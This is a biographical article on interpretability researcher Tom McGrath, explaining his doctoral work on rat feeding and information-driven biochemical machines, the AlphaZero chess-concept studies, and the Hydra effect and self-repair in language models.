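# The career of Tom McGrath, interpretability researcher at DeepMind and Goodfire

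## Doctoral research at Imperial College London, to 2019

Thomas Michael (Tom) McGrath is an applied mathematician who studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their answers. He is chief scientist and co-founder of Goodfire, a start-up that does this research, and previously worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from 2019 to late 2023. He gives these dates in his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. His doctorate at Imperial College London was on appetite in rats and the physics of information.

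McGrath's later work is in interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how it reaches its outputs. A neural network takes its input, such as a chess position or a piece of text, as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by weights set during training, adds up the results and passes a new list to the next layer, until the last layer gives an output. Activations, the numbers computed along the way, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Nobody picks the weights by hand, so an engineer can print out every activation and still not know what any of them represents.

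Mechanistic interpretability is the part of this study that examines the network's internal workings. In an August 2024 interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath explained the name by distinguishing this work from saliency maps, which show which parts of an input matter most to the output, and from methods such as LIME, which build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Mechanistic work goes through the actual network layer by layer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) makes the same distinction for monitoring AI systems today, between "black-box" methods, which use a model's outputs and written reasoning, and "white-box" methods, which use its activations.

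A probe is one of the simplest tools for looking inside. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chess network keeps track of material advantage, meaning which side has the more valuable pieces. That is a concept, a property of the input that people can name. The researcher records the activations *a* of one layer for thousands of positions, works out the material advantage in each by counting pieces, and fits a formula such as

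ŷ = w·a + b

where ŷ is the predicted advantage and *w* and *b* are numbers chosen to make the predictions as close as possible. The test comes on positions left out of the fitting. If the probe does well there, the layer carries the concept in a form that a weighted sum can read off. Whether the network makes any use of it is a separate matter, and to settle that one has to change the activations and see if the output changes too.

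### The thesis and its dates

Imperial's repository dates McGrath's PhD thesis, *Energetics, Information, and self-regulation*, to June 2019 and the award of the degree to February 2020. He wrote it in the Department of Mathematics under Nick Jones, a mathematician, and Kevin Murphy, an endocrinologist, with funding from the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council. By his own account he was still doing the PhD in 2016, so the online profiles that say he finished that year cannot be right.

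McGrath's thesis starts from the observation that all living things have to obtain energy, learn about their surroundings and keep their internal state steady. In it, he looks for general statements about learning and self-regulation that hold from bacteria to mammals. Part I covers self-regulation, using feeding as the example, and Part II covers the energy cost of learning and of using what has been learned.

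### How rats decide to eat

McGrath, Spreckley and colleagues published the feeding work in *PLOS Biology* in 2019 as *The homeostatic dynamics of feeding behaviour identify novel mechanisms of anorectic* (appetite-reducing) *agents*. How often a rat switches between eating and other activities depends on how full its stomach is, which changes constantly. The usual way to describe an animal's behaviour, a chart of how often it switches from each activity to each other one, therefore does not work for eating.

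The paper's answer is a piecewise deterministic Markov process, a kind of model in which one quantity changes smoothly by a fixed rule while the behaviour jumps at random. The smooth quantity here is fullness, *x*, roughly the contents of the stomach and small intestine. During a feeding bout it rises at a steady rate ρ, and at all other times it drains at a rate proportional to its square root:

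dx/dt = ρ (eating)

dx/dt = −k√x (not eating)

Because the gut drains at a rate proportional to the square root of its fullness *x*, it empties completely in a finite time, 2√x₀/k from a starting fullness x₀. If the rate were proportional to *x* itself, fullness would keep falling but never reach zero.

A bout ends at random, with the same chance at every moment. The rat then either stops the meal or carries on. The probability of stopping is 1/(1 + e^(−T₁(x−T₂))), an S-shaped curve in which x is fullness, T₂ is the fullness at which stopping and continuing are equally likely, and T₁ sets how sharp the change is. If the meal goes on, there is a short pause whose length doesn't depend on fullness. If it stops, a long gap begins, and the chance per unit of time that the rat starts eating again is 1/(L₁ + L₂x), where L₁ sets the wait on an empty gut and L₂ sets how much fullness adds to it.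 Because eating changes fullness, each bout also affects the odds of the next switch.

To fit the model, the team recorded individual feeding bouts in male Wistar rats and tested the effects of four substances: the gut hormones GLP-1 and PYY3-36, the fat-tissue hormone leptin, and lithium chloride, which reduces eating by causing nausea. Rats in the night-time experiments could eat freely beforehand, while those in the daytime drug experiments had fasted overnight.

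| Substance | Dose per kg of body weight (number of rats) | Main effects in the model |
|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 | Night: 30 nmol (8), 100 nmol (8), 300 nmol (9) | Shorter bouts, faster eating |
| PYY3-36 | Night: 1.5 nmol (12), 100 nmol (11), 300 nmol (14). Day: same doses (8, 6, 9) | Shorter, faster bouts at night and the reverse by day; at the high dose, meals end at lower fullness |
| Leptin | Night: 2 mg (6) | Meals likely to end whatever the fullness |
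| Lithium chloride | Day: 32 mg (10), 64 mg (9) | Meals end at lower fullness |
| Saline (comparison) | Night (24), day (13) | |

A further 11 rats, given no drug, ate under observation for three days after a fast.

A single recording might hold only five to ten meals, too few to estimate one rat's parameters precisely. McGrath and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats each rat's parameters as draws from a distribution for its group. The model estimates the rats and the group together, giving a range of plausible values for every parameter. Data from the rest of the group improve the estimates for a rat with few recorded meals, and the spread of the group distribution shows how much individuals really differ. Simulated rats with the estimated parameters ate about as much as the real ones across the different drugs, times of day and feeding histories. The fitted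 model also predicted the gap between meals better than the older "satiety ratio", which compares a gap only with the size of the meal before it and doesn't account for food left over from earlier meals.

The main finding was that the drugs do not reproduce natural satiety. Well-fed rats eat in longer, slower bouts than fasted ones, but rats given GLP-1 ate in short, fast bouts, although they ate less overall. The paper concludes that the drugs create a state unlike either hunger or ordinary fullness. The evidence for this is clearest for GLP-1. The paper's discussion calls the effect of PYY3-36 on bouts marginal, and it is inconsistent about lithium chloride, describing it as speeding up eating in one passage and slowing it in the closing summary.

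Fullness had the strongest effect on the gaps between meals in well-fed rats during the day, when they tended to wait until the gut was empty before eating again. At night the gaps were shorter and depended less on fullness. Most of the drugs barely changed these gaps. This matters because, in the model, the average gap grows linearly with fullness in most conditions. If something makes a rat stop its meals at 20 per cent higher fullness, the typical wait before the next meal also grows by 20 per cent, so total intake hardly changes. Other researchers had found that switching off a group of brainstem neurons made mice eat much bigger meals but no more in total, and McGrath and colleagues reproduced this pattern in simulation.

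Targeting the gap between meals directly might therefore work better. In simulations of rats at night, a ban on eating for 45 minutes after each meal cut intake about as much as a high dose of PYY3-36, and adding the ban to the drug cut it further. Slowing gut emptying by 20 per cent had a similar effect. The authors tested neither intervention in live rats, and they point out that rodents can adapt to restricted feeding times. The model also leaves out the short-term slowing of the stomach that GLP-1 and PYY3-36 cause, on the grounds that both hormones break down quickly after a single injection.

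### Turning information into work

Part II of the thesis concerns a link between information and energy. Two things carry mutual information when knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. Physicists had already shown that such a correlation is a store of usable energy, even between objects that no longer interact:

F(X,Y) = F(X) + F(Y) + kT·I(X;Y)

Here F is free energy, which limits how much work one can extract from a system, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature and I(X;Y) is the mutual information, measured in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Most earlier proposals for machines that run on information used abstract strings of 0s and 1s. In *Biochemical machines for the interconversion of mutual information and work* (2016), McGrath and Jones wanted such a machine to be made of real kinds of molecules. Their co-authors were Pieter Rein ten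 Wolde, of the AMOLF institute in Amsterdam, and Thomas Ouldridge, of Imperial's bioengineering department.

Their device is an enzyme that meets pairs of molecules one after another along a polymer. The first place in each pair holds a molecule either in a plain form, X, or with a phosphate group attached, X*. The second place holds an activator, Y, or nothing. Around the enzyme is a bath of ATP and ADP, the charged and spent forms of the molecule that cells use to carry energy. If Y is present, the enzyme switches on and can move a phosphate in either direction:

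X* + ADP ⇌ X + ATP

If Y is absent, nothing happens. Making ATP in a bath that already has more ATP than ADP counts as work, just as pumping water uphill does.

If X and X* are equally common and equally stable, an enzyme that is always on gains nothing, because it meets X as often as X*. But if Y is mostly next to X*, the enzyme is on mainly where the reaction makes ATP, and it can run against the load.

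The paper describes the pairs by the fraction of X*, *q*, and the chance of a mismatch, ψ, meaning an X* without Y or an X with it. When q = 0.5 and ψ = 0.1, nine pairs in ten match, and the uncertainty about one member of a pair is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Knowing the other member reduces this to 0.325 nats. The difference, about 0.37 nats, is the shared information, so the correlation stores about 0.37 kT of free energy per pair.

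How much of this the enzyme can recover depends on the load. Let the bath hold ATP and ADP in the proportion 1 + α to 1 − α. If the enzyme has ample time at each pair, the average work per pair comes to

kT · ln[(1 + α)/(1 − α)] · (0.8 − α)/4

The logarithm is the energy needed to make one ATP, which grows with α. The last factor is the net number of ATP molecules made per pair, which falls as α grows and reaches zero at 0.8. The product is largest near α = 0.43, where every hundred pairs yield about nine ATP molecules, each requiring 0.92 kT. The maximum work is therefore about 0.09 kT per pair, or 23 per cent of the stored energy.

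No other setting with q = 0.5 is much more efficient, since McGrath and colleagues put the maximum efficiency at about one quarter. Efficiency is limited because a light load lets the reaction run freely but wastes most of the energy, while with a load that almost balances the correlation, little energy is wasted but the reaction barely runs.

When X* is more common than X, the molecules are a fuel even when uncorrelated. For some settings at q = 0.7, the initial correlation increases the work extracted, yet at least as much mutual information remains at the end as at the start. The reaction has to use up the original correlation before it builds one of the opposite kind, and in doing so the enzyme makes more ATP than it would from uncorrelated pairs. The abstract of McGrath's thesis describes information in such a regime as a catalyst.

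The paper is entirely theoretical. It sketches how one might build the polymer from folded DNA, and its main calculations set all reaction rates equal for simplicity. It also accounts for the work needed to pull the molecules past the machine, which earlier designs tended to ignore. In a second version, the enzyme drifts among fixed pairs without outside help. In 200 simulations of 1,000 pairs each, the average work settled at the value calculated for the first device.

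In the thesis, McGrath also analyses a physical system that does supervised learning, adjusting itself to labelled examples as they arrive. According to the abstract, learning in this system is inherently a non-equilibrium process, so it cannot take place once the system is in balance with its surroundings.

### From applied mathematics to machine learning

McGrath's writing on biology during his doctorate also covered machine learning. In *Quantitative approaches to energy and glucose homeostasis* (2018), McGrath, Murphy and Jones reviewed mathematical models of blood sugar, body weight and feeding alongside newer methods that learn patterns directly from data, and argued for combining the two. For example, a learning algorithm can predict a person's blood glucose half an hour after a meal from past readings and the meal's contents alone, but a physiological model can first use these to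 estimate things that are hard to measure, such as insulin levels, and pass the estimates to the algorithm as extra inputs. They found that researchers had made little use of this approach. They also stressed how much people differ in their responses, which a forecast fitted to the average person would miss.

McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that he was first drawn to AI by a talk on "thought vectors" by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He connected it with the finding that networks can represent words as lists of numbers in which the step from "king" to "queen" matches the step from "man" to "woman". In 2016, during his PhD, he felt that "this AI thing could be pretty big". He then moved from what he calls an applied maths and statistics PhD towards machine learning, and joined DeepMind's safety team in 2019.

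## The DeepMind safety team and the AlphaZero chess studies, 2019 to 2023

McGrath joined DeepMind's safety team in 2019 and first worked on how to describe what a trained agent is doing. His co-authors included Vladimir Mikulik, Tim Genewein, Pedro Ortega and Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder.

One of their subjects was meta-learning, or training a network on many short tasks of one kind so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Suppose each task is a coin with its own unknown bias, and the network has to predict every flip from the earlier ones. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the chance of heads after *h* heads in *n* flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Statisticians call a predictor that follows this rule Bayes-optimal. It only has to remember two counts, heads and tails. In their 2020 NeurIPS paper *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik,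 Delétang and colleagues asked whether trained networks arrive at the same calculation or only give similar answers.

The team used 14 tasks with known optimal solutions: ten in prediction, and four in which the agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. To compare how the two worked internally, the team fitted a map from the optimal agent's memory to the network's activations, and another in the opposite direction, and checked how well states and outputs matched after translation. The states matched closely in almost every task, but they often matched about as well in untrained networks. The team suspected that even a random network with memory keeps some trace of its inputs, which a flexible map can pick out. Probes can mislead in the same way, and the chess study had to guard against this.

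In *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees*, Genewein, McGrath and colleagues (2020) studied cause and effect using probability trees, which draw a random process as a series of branching steps. Unlike the usual causal diagrams, a probability tree can have Y causing Z on one branch and Z causing Y on another. The paper gives algorithms for working out what follows from seeing an event, what follows from making it happen, and what would have happened otherwise. Seeing an event can support conclusions that making it happen does not. For example, a falling barometer is evidence about the weather, but not if someone pushed the needle down by hand. The order of seeing and making can also change the result. In the paper's running example, a certain event has a probability of 5/8 if Y is set before Z is observed, and 3/5 if Z is observed first.

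*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Ortega, 2021), which McGrath co-authored, presents a procedure for applying causal reasoning to AI agents. An analyst proposes a simple causal explanation, such as that an agent prefers green apples to red ones, and tests it with the tools of causal analysis. The paper calls these explanations mechanistic, but they describe the causes of behaviour without examining the inside of the network. The procedure takes a lot of human labour but produces explanations that people can understand.

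### Human concepts in a self-taught network

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) purely by playing against itself, and reached superhuman strength in all three. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead.

Researchers had already found human concepts inside networks trained on human data, often with human labels. For example, they had found single neurons in an image classifier that respond to snow. AlphaZero, however, had learned chess without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether its network still represents positions in terms that chess players would recognise. They studied only the network, without AlphaZero's search.

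McGrath was first author and shared equal credit with Andrei Kapishnikov of Google Brain, then a separate AI group within Google. Been Kim, also at Google Brain, had led the earlier work on "concept activation vectors" that the probes adapt. Nenad Tomašev, Ulrich Paquet and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already worked with Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, to try out new chess rules using AlphaZero. For this study, Kramnik analyzed AlphaZero's games qualitatively. Adam Pearce of Google Brain was the remaining author.

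The team defined a concept as a rule that turns any chess position into a number. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with a scoring formula written by programmers. These cover features such as material, king safety and mobility, often with separate versions for each side and each phase of the game. The team programmed another 116, mostly more specific, such as whether a knight is attacking two more valuable pieces at once.

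The main body of the network has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations. The researchers saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, during a million steps of training. From 100,000 recorded human games they drew up to 100,000 positions for fitting each probe and 30,000 for testing it. For every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they fitted a separate linear probe, choosing the weights *w* and constant *b* to minimise

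average of (w·a + b − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Here *a* stands for the layer's activations, *c* is the true value of the concept, and λ sets the strength of a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. With so many activations available, an unrestricted probe could learn complicated relationships of its own. (For yes-or-no concepts the team used a version that predicts a probability.) The score on the test positions is

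r² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe)/(squared errors from always guessing the average)

so 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the version published in *PNAS* with Martin Wattenberg as an additional author, lists three baselines. One set of probes used the raw input instead of a layer, another used an untrained network, and a third was given random labels to predict and scored zero everywhere. The raw-input baseline matters because some concepts, such as the number of pieces a player has, are easy to read from the input, so a high score for them is not evidence of learning. No layer can add information about a position that the input lacks, but a layer can rearrange the information so that it can be extracted with a weighted sum. Improvement over the baselines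 measures this rearrangement.

### One concept from start to finish

For each concept, the team plotted the probe's score against layer and training step. They called the result a what-when-where plot, which shows what the network learns, when in training it learns it, and where in its layers.

Early in training, for example, the probes are very poor at predicting Stockfish's total score, its overall assessment of who stands better. Their accuracy starts to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and by 64,000 steps r² exceeds 0.75 once a position has passed through ten layers. This means the probe's squared errors are less than a quarter of those from guessing the average. Accuracy levels off at around 128,000 steps. It follows a similar course for many other concepts, and a second training run produced much the same plots.

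McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for this concept was most wrong. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, typically in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to allow for the capture, because its search continues until such exchanges are over. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for what comes next. The researchers found this pattern in the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried.

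Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, and did so better in later layers, another sign that the network looks ahead. In the fully trained network, Stockfish's score for threats was easiest to predict in an early layer and then became harder to predict. The network may use this information in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Some concepts never became readable to the probes, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns.

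The team then tried to predict the network's expected result from the concepts. After 128,000 training steps, a formula using only differences in piece counts gave the pieces roughly their standard chess-book values. With a broader set of concepts, material became important first, and king safety, threats and mobility did not gain substantial weight until about 32,000 steps.

### Openings and Kramnik's analysis

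AlphaZero's openings also changed suddenly during the same period of training. Until about 25,000 steps, the network gave all 20 legal first moves similar probabilities. Over the next few tens of thousands of steps, it came to favor the standard openings.

To compare this with human history, McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves as entropy, in bits. Twenty equally likely moves give log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, AlphaZero's figure had fallen to an average of 2.86, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Human first moves became more varied over time. In games recorded between 1400 and 1800 the figure was 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits among top players.

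It is hard to say how much this contrast means. The database has only 135 games from before 1800, by players who already knew the game well, while AlphaZero's history includes games it played as a beginner. Its training also adds random variation to encourage exploration.

AlphaZero's training runs also did not always end with the same opening choices. In the Ruy Lopez, an old and heavily studied opening, many experts now consider two of Black's replies equally good. In two of four training runs, the network ended up giving one reply probabilities of 86 and 89 per cent. In the other two, it gave 89 and 93 per cent to the Berlin defence, which Kramnik had made fashionable at the top level.

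Kramnik studied games between checkpoints from the same training run before seeing any of the other results. He found that the 16,000-step version evaluated material only crudely. It lost all 100 of its games to the 32,000-step version. The 64,000-step version was better at judging king safety and attacks, and it beat the 32,000-step version 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss. At 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was better still at judging which attacks would succeed. Kramnik's account fits the order in which the concepts gained weight in the team's formula, but it is one expert's interpretation of a sample of games.

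Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned short-term tactics before long-term positional play. To test this, the team had two pairs of checkpoints each play 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. The later version's advantage was slightly larger in the sharp games, at 365 Elo rating points compared with 343 for one pair and 152 compared with 123 for the other. McGrath and colleagues called this circumstantial evidence.

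### Patterns nobody had named

Probes can only find concepts that someone has thought to list. To look for others, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation. Every layer has 256 activations for each square of the board, and the method approximates the table *Z* of these numbers as a product:

Z ≈ ΩF

Each of the 36 rows of *F* is a pattern across the 256 activations, and the same patterns apply to all positions. The entries of Ω give the strength of each pattern on each square. No entry can be negative, so patterns cannot cancel each other out.

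When the researchers drew the strengths on a chessboard, some of the patterns had a clear meaning. One showed where diagonally moving pieces could go. In the first layer it showed moves of no more than three squares, because each step of the calculation combines only neighbouring squares and longer moves take several layers to work out. Another, in the third layer, counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

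### The limits of probing

A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The probe may be picking up something else that usually occurs with the concept, and testing on new positions won't reveal this if the two also occur together there.

McGrath and colleagues explain why the usual remedy, changing one thing and seeing what happens, is awkward in chess. If a queen is shielding its own king from attack, for example, one can't remove the chance to capture the queen without putting the king in check, which also alters many other concepts. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network in a state that never arises in play, so that the later layers produce nonsense.

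A low score doesn't prove that the network lacks a concept either. If the network marks the square where the opponent's queen can be captured, a probe limited to a few activations will cover the squares where this happens most often and miss the rest. Some concepts, such as Stockfish's threat score, also mix fact with judgement. If a probe predicts that score badly, the network may not represent the threats, or it may represent them but weigh them differently. There is also no value of r² above which a concept is definitely present.

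In an online discussion of the paper, McGrath said it didn't contain much interpretability and called it "meta-interpretability", a study of whether interpretability should be possible in principle. Correlations are good enough evidence for that narrower question. If the probes had found nothing, there would have been little reason to expect anyone could explain AlphaZero's moves in human terms.

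### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

The journal paper ended with the question of whether researchers could go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new. Lisa Schut, a doctoral student at Oxford who did the work at Google DeepMind, led the attempt, with Tomašev, McGrath, Hassabis, Paquet and Kim. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they examined AlphaZero's search as well as its network because they wanted to find ideas that unfold over several moves.

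They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each, the search gives a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in the activations that separates the two at every step *t*:

v·a(preferred, t) ≥ v·a(inferior, t)

They looked for the direction with the smallest total weight among those that meet this condition, which favours simple answers. A *v* of all zeros also satisfies the inequality as written, so in practice the calculation needs some way to exclude it. If AlphaZero chooses a line because that line avoids something, the inequality is reversed.

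Most directions found this way are useless or apply to only one position, so the team first filtered the candidate concepts by whether they could be taught. For each concept, the team collected other positions that satisfied the same condition. It then chose as a student an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of those positions. The team trained the student on some of the positions, tested it on the rest, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

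The second filter tested for novelty. The team compared the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with those on as many from human games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games 7,857, a hint that AlphaZero's games contain something extra. The team kept a concept only if, for any given number of directions, those drawn from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those drawn from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates. Because the filter tests how the network represents human games, it can't rule out that some player has had the same idea.

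Schut and her co-authors also intervened on the network's activations, which the earlier study had not done. Using puzzles grouped by strategic theme, they found a direction for each theme and pushed the activations towards it. The network could then solve more of that theme's puzzles, especially when the direction had identified the theme accurately. This is evidence that the network's choice of move depends on these directions, though humans already knew the themes tested.

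Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the new concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. A correct answer meant AlphaZero's move. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the *PNAS* version of the study, give the scores:

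| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying AlphaZero's calculations, and two of four afterwards.

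Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If scores change by whole puzzles, eight rises, three ties and two falls with this average imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

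The players' scores may also have risen because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because they had learned to look for stranger moves. The authors raise both possibilities, though they doubt that players this experienced would need prompting to look for such moves. They describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one. It shows only that a few elite players agreed with AlphaZero more often after briefly studying its calculations. Testing whether they had learned the particular concepts would require a second group that spent the same time on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles.

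## Language models, departure from DeepMind and the founding of Goodfire, 2022 to 2024

When McGrath turned to language models, his main method was to change their activations, which the first chess study had not done with AlphaZero. One difficulty was that when he removed one part of a model, later parts often compensated for it.

A language model processes text as a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens. Most of these models are transformers, which combine attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and each consists of several heads working in parallel. MLP layers process the activations at each token separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the model computes the logits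 from the final total. A researcher can therefore split the logit of a word such as "baseball" into contributions from individual layers, if the rescaling step just before the logits is held fixed.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz, János Kramár and two of McGrath's earlier collaborators, Mikulik and Legg, compared two ways of measuring how much a layer matters. One is the layer's direct effect, which is its own contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. The other is ablation, which involves removing or replacing part of a network's computation to see what changes.

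The team used a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, built to the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". To ablate an attention layer, they replaced its output with the same layer's output on an unrelated prompt. They did this with 15 alternative prompts because the results varied a lot between replacements.

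The effect of ablating a layer should be larger than the layer's direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers, however, the ablation effect was smaller, and the two measures were poorly correlated outside the late layers.

To find out why, the team remeasured every layer's direct effect after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The name comes from the Hydra, the monster of Greek myth that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. McGrath and colleagues admit the name doesn't quite fit, because sometimes only one head grows and the recovery is incomplete.

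Late MLP layers also responded to ablation. In the intact model they tend to lower the logit of the leading token, which the paper calls erasure. After an ablation that logit is already smaller, and these layers reduce it by less.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two responses combine. Suppose three layers contribute to the logit of "baseball":

| Contribution | Intact model | A removed, no response | A removed, later layers respond |
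|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Late MLP layer | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

Removing A takes away 1.0, but the total falls by only 0.3 because B adds 0.4 more and the MLP layer subtracts 0.3 less. Someone who looked only at the total would rank A below a layer with a direct effect of 0.4 that nothing compensates for.

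The 70 per cent recovery in this example is about what the team found at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. The size of the compensation followed the size of the direct effect most closely at layer 23, where it explained 92 per cent of the variance in how the network changed, the paper's best-known number. In earlier layers, other attention layers did much of the compensating, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from reduced erasure.

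The paper uses a toy model to separate the two mechanisms. Let a component pass on its input, *x* = *u*, and let the rest of the network add some function *f*:

y = x + f(x, u)

With erasure, *f* = −*x*, so the output *y* is always zero. With self-repair, *f* is zero when *x* = *u* and equals *u* otherwise, so *y* is always *u*. Setting *x* to zero therefore leaves *y* unchanged in both cases, even though the network always cancels the component's contribution under erasure, while an intact component supplies the whole output under self-repair.

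A weak ablation result is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues even suggest that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. They found the problem while trying to automate ablation studies with an algorithm that removes parts of a network and records which ones matter. Such an algorithm would partly rank components by how well the network compensates for their removal, though its results would still be somewhat informative because compensation is usually incomplete. Relying on direct effects instead can also mislead, since a later MLP layer may undo part of what a layer contributes.

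The reason for this ability is unclear, since nobody ablates a model's layers in normal use. Other researchers had found "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, caused them. DeepMind had trained its model without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself may sometimes break a component, which would make backups useful.

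### Later work on self-repair

The Hydra study examined whole layers at a time, in one model and with one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several families of models, using text like the models' training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

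Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda had thought that ablating whole layers might be too drastic and that ablating single heads would give cleaner results, but it did not.

They also found that some of the repair, possibly 30 per cent, comes from the rescaling step before the logits. The model divides the residual stream by a factor *S* that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the factor falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

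change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If a token has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31. The 2 per cent change in scale makes up for nearly two fifths of the loss, without any later layer reacting. Self-repair therefore looks less like a purpose-built backup system than the Hydra image suggests. Rushing and Nanda did confirm the erasure in MLP layers, and traced it to small sets of neurons that differ from prompt to prompt.

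Another partial explanation of self-repair came from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a paper McGrath had worked on with Neel Nanda, who went on to lead DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The paper set out to explain everything that a single attention head in GPT-2 Small does. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head finds the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely. This explanation accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect. When an ablation weakens the prediction, such a head suppresses it less, which produces self-repair.

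In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found layers opposing each other in unablated models. They compared the directions of neighbouring layers' contributions on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). In a space of 4,096 dimensions, unrelated layers should score very close to 0. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

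If a layer normally cancels part of what the previous layer adds, removing the earlier layer also removes the need for that correction, so the net loss is smaller. That would produce some of the compensation McGrath and colleagues saw. It can't be the whole explanation, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model in which researchers first noticed backup heads.

### Models with known workings

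In all these studies, researchers could not check their explanations against the true algorithm inside the trained model, because nobody knows what it is. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), which McGrath also co-authored, offered a way around this problem. Tracr is a compiler that converts a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer that runs it, without any training.

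For example, a program might report what fraction of the letters so far are x. In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each x with 1 and everything else with 0, and an attention layer then averages the marks. A researcher can test whether an interpretability method recovers these two steps. Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on a real model.

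McGrath's MATS profile also lists work at DeepMind on the science of training data, on the quality of the human-feedback data used to tune models, and on evaluating general-purpose agents.

### Who founded DeepMind's interpretability team

Goodfire's funding announcement, *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024), credits McGrath with founding DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. On its website, the company says only that its staff include "founding members of interpretability efforts" at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, describes him as a co-founder of the team, but it also misdates his PhD to 2016.

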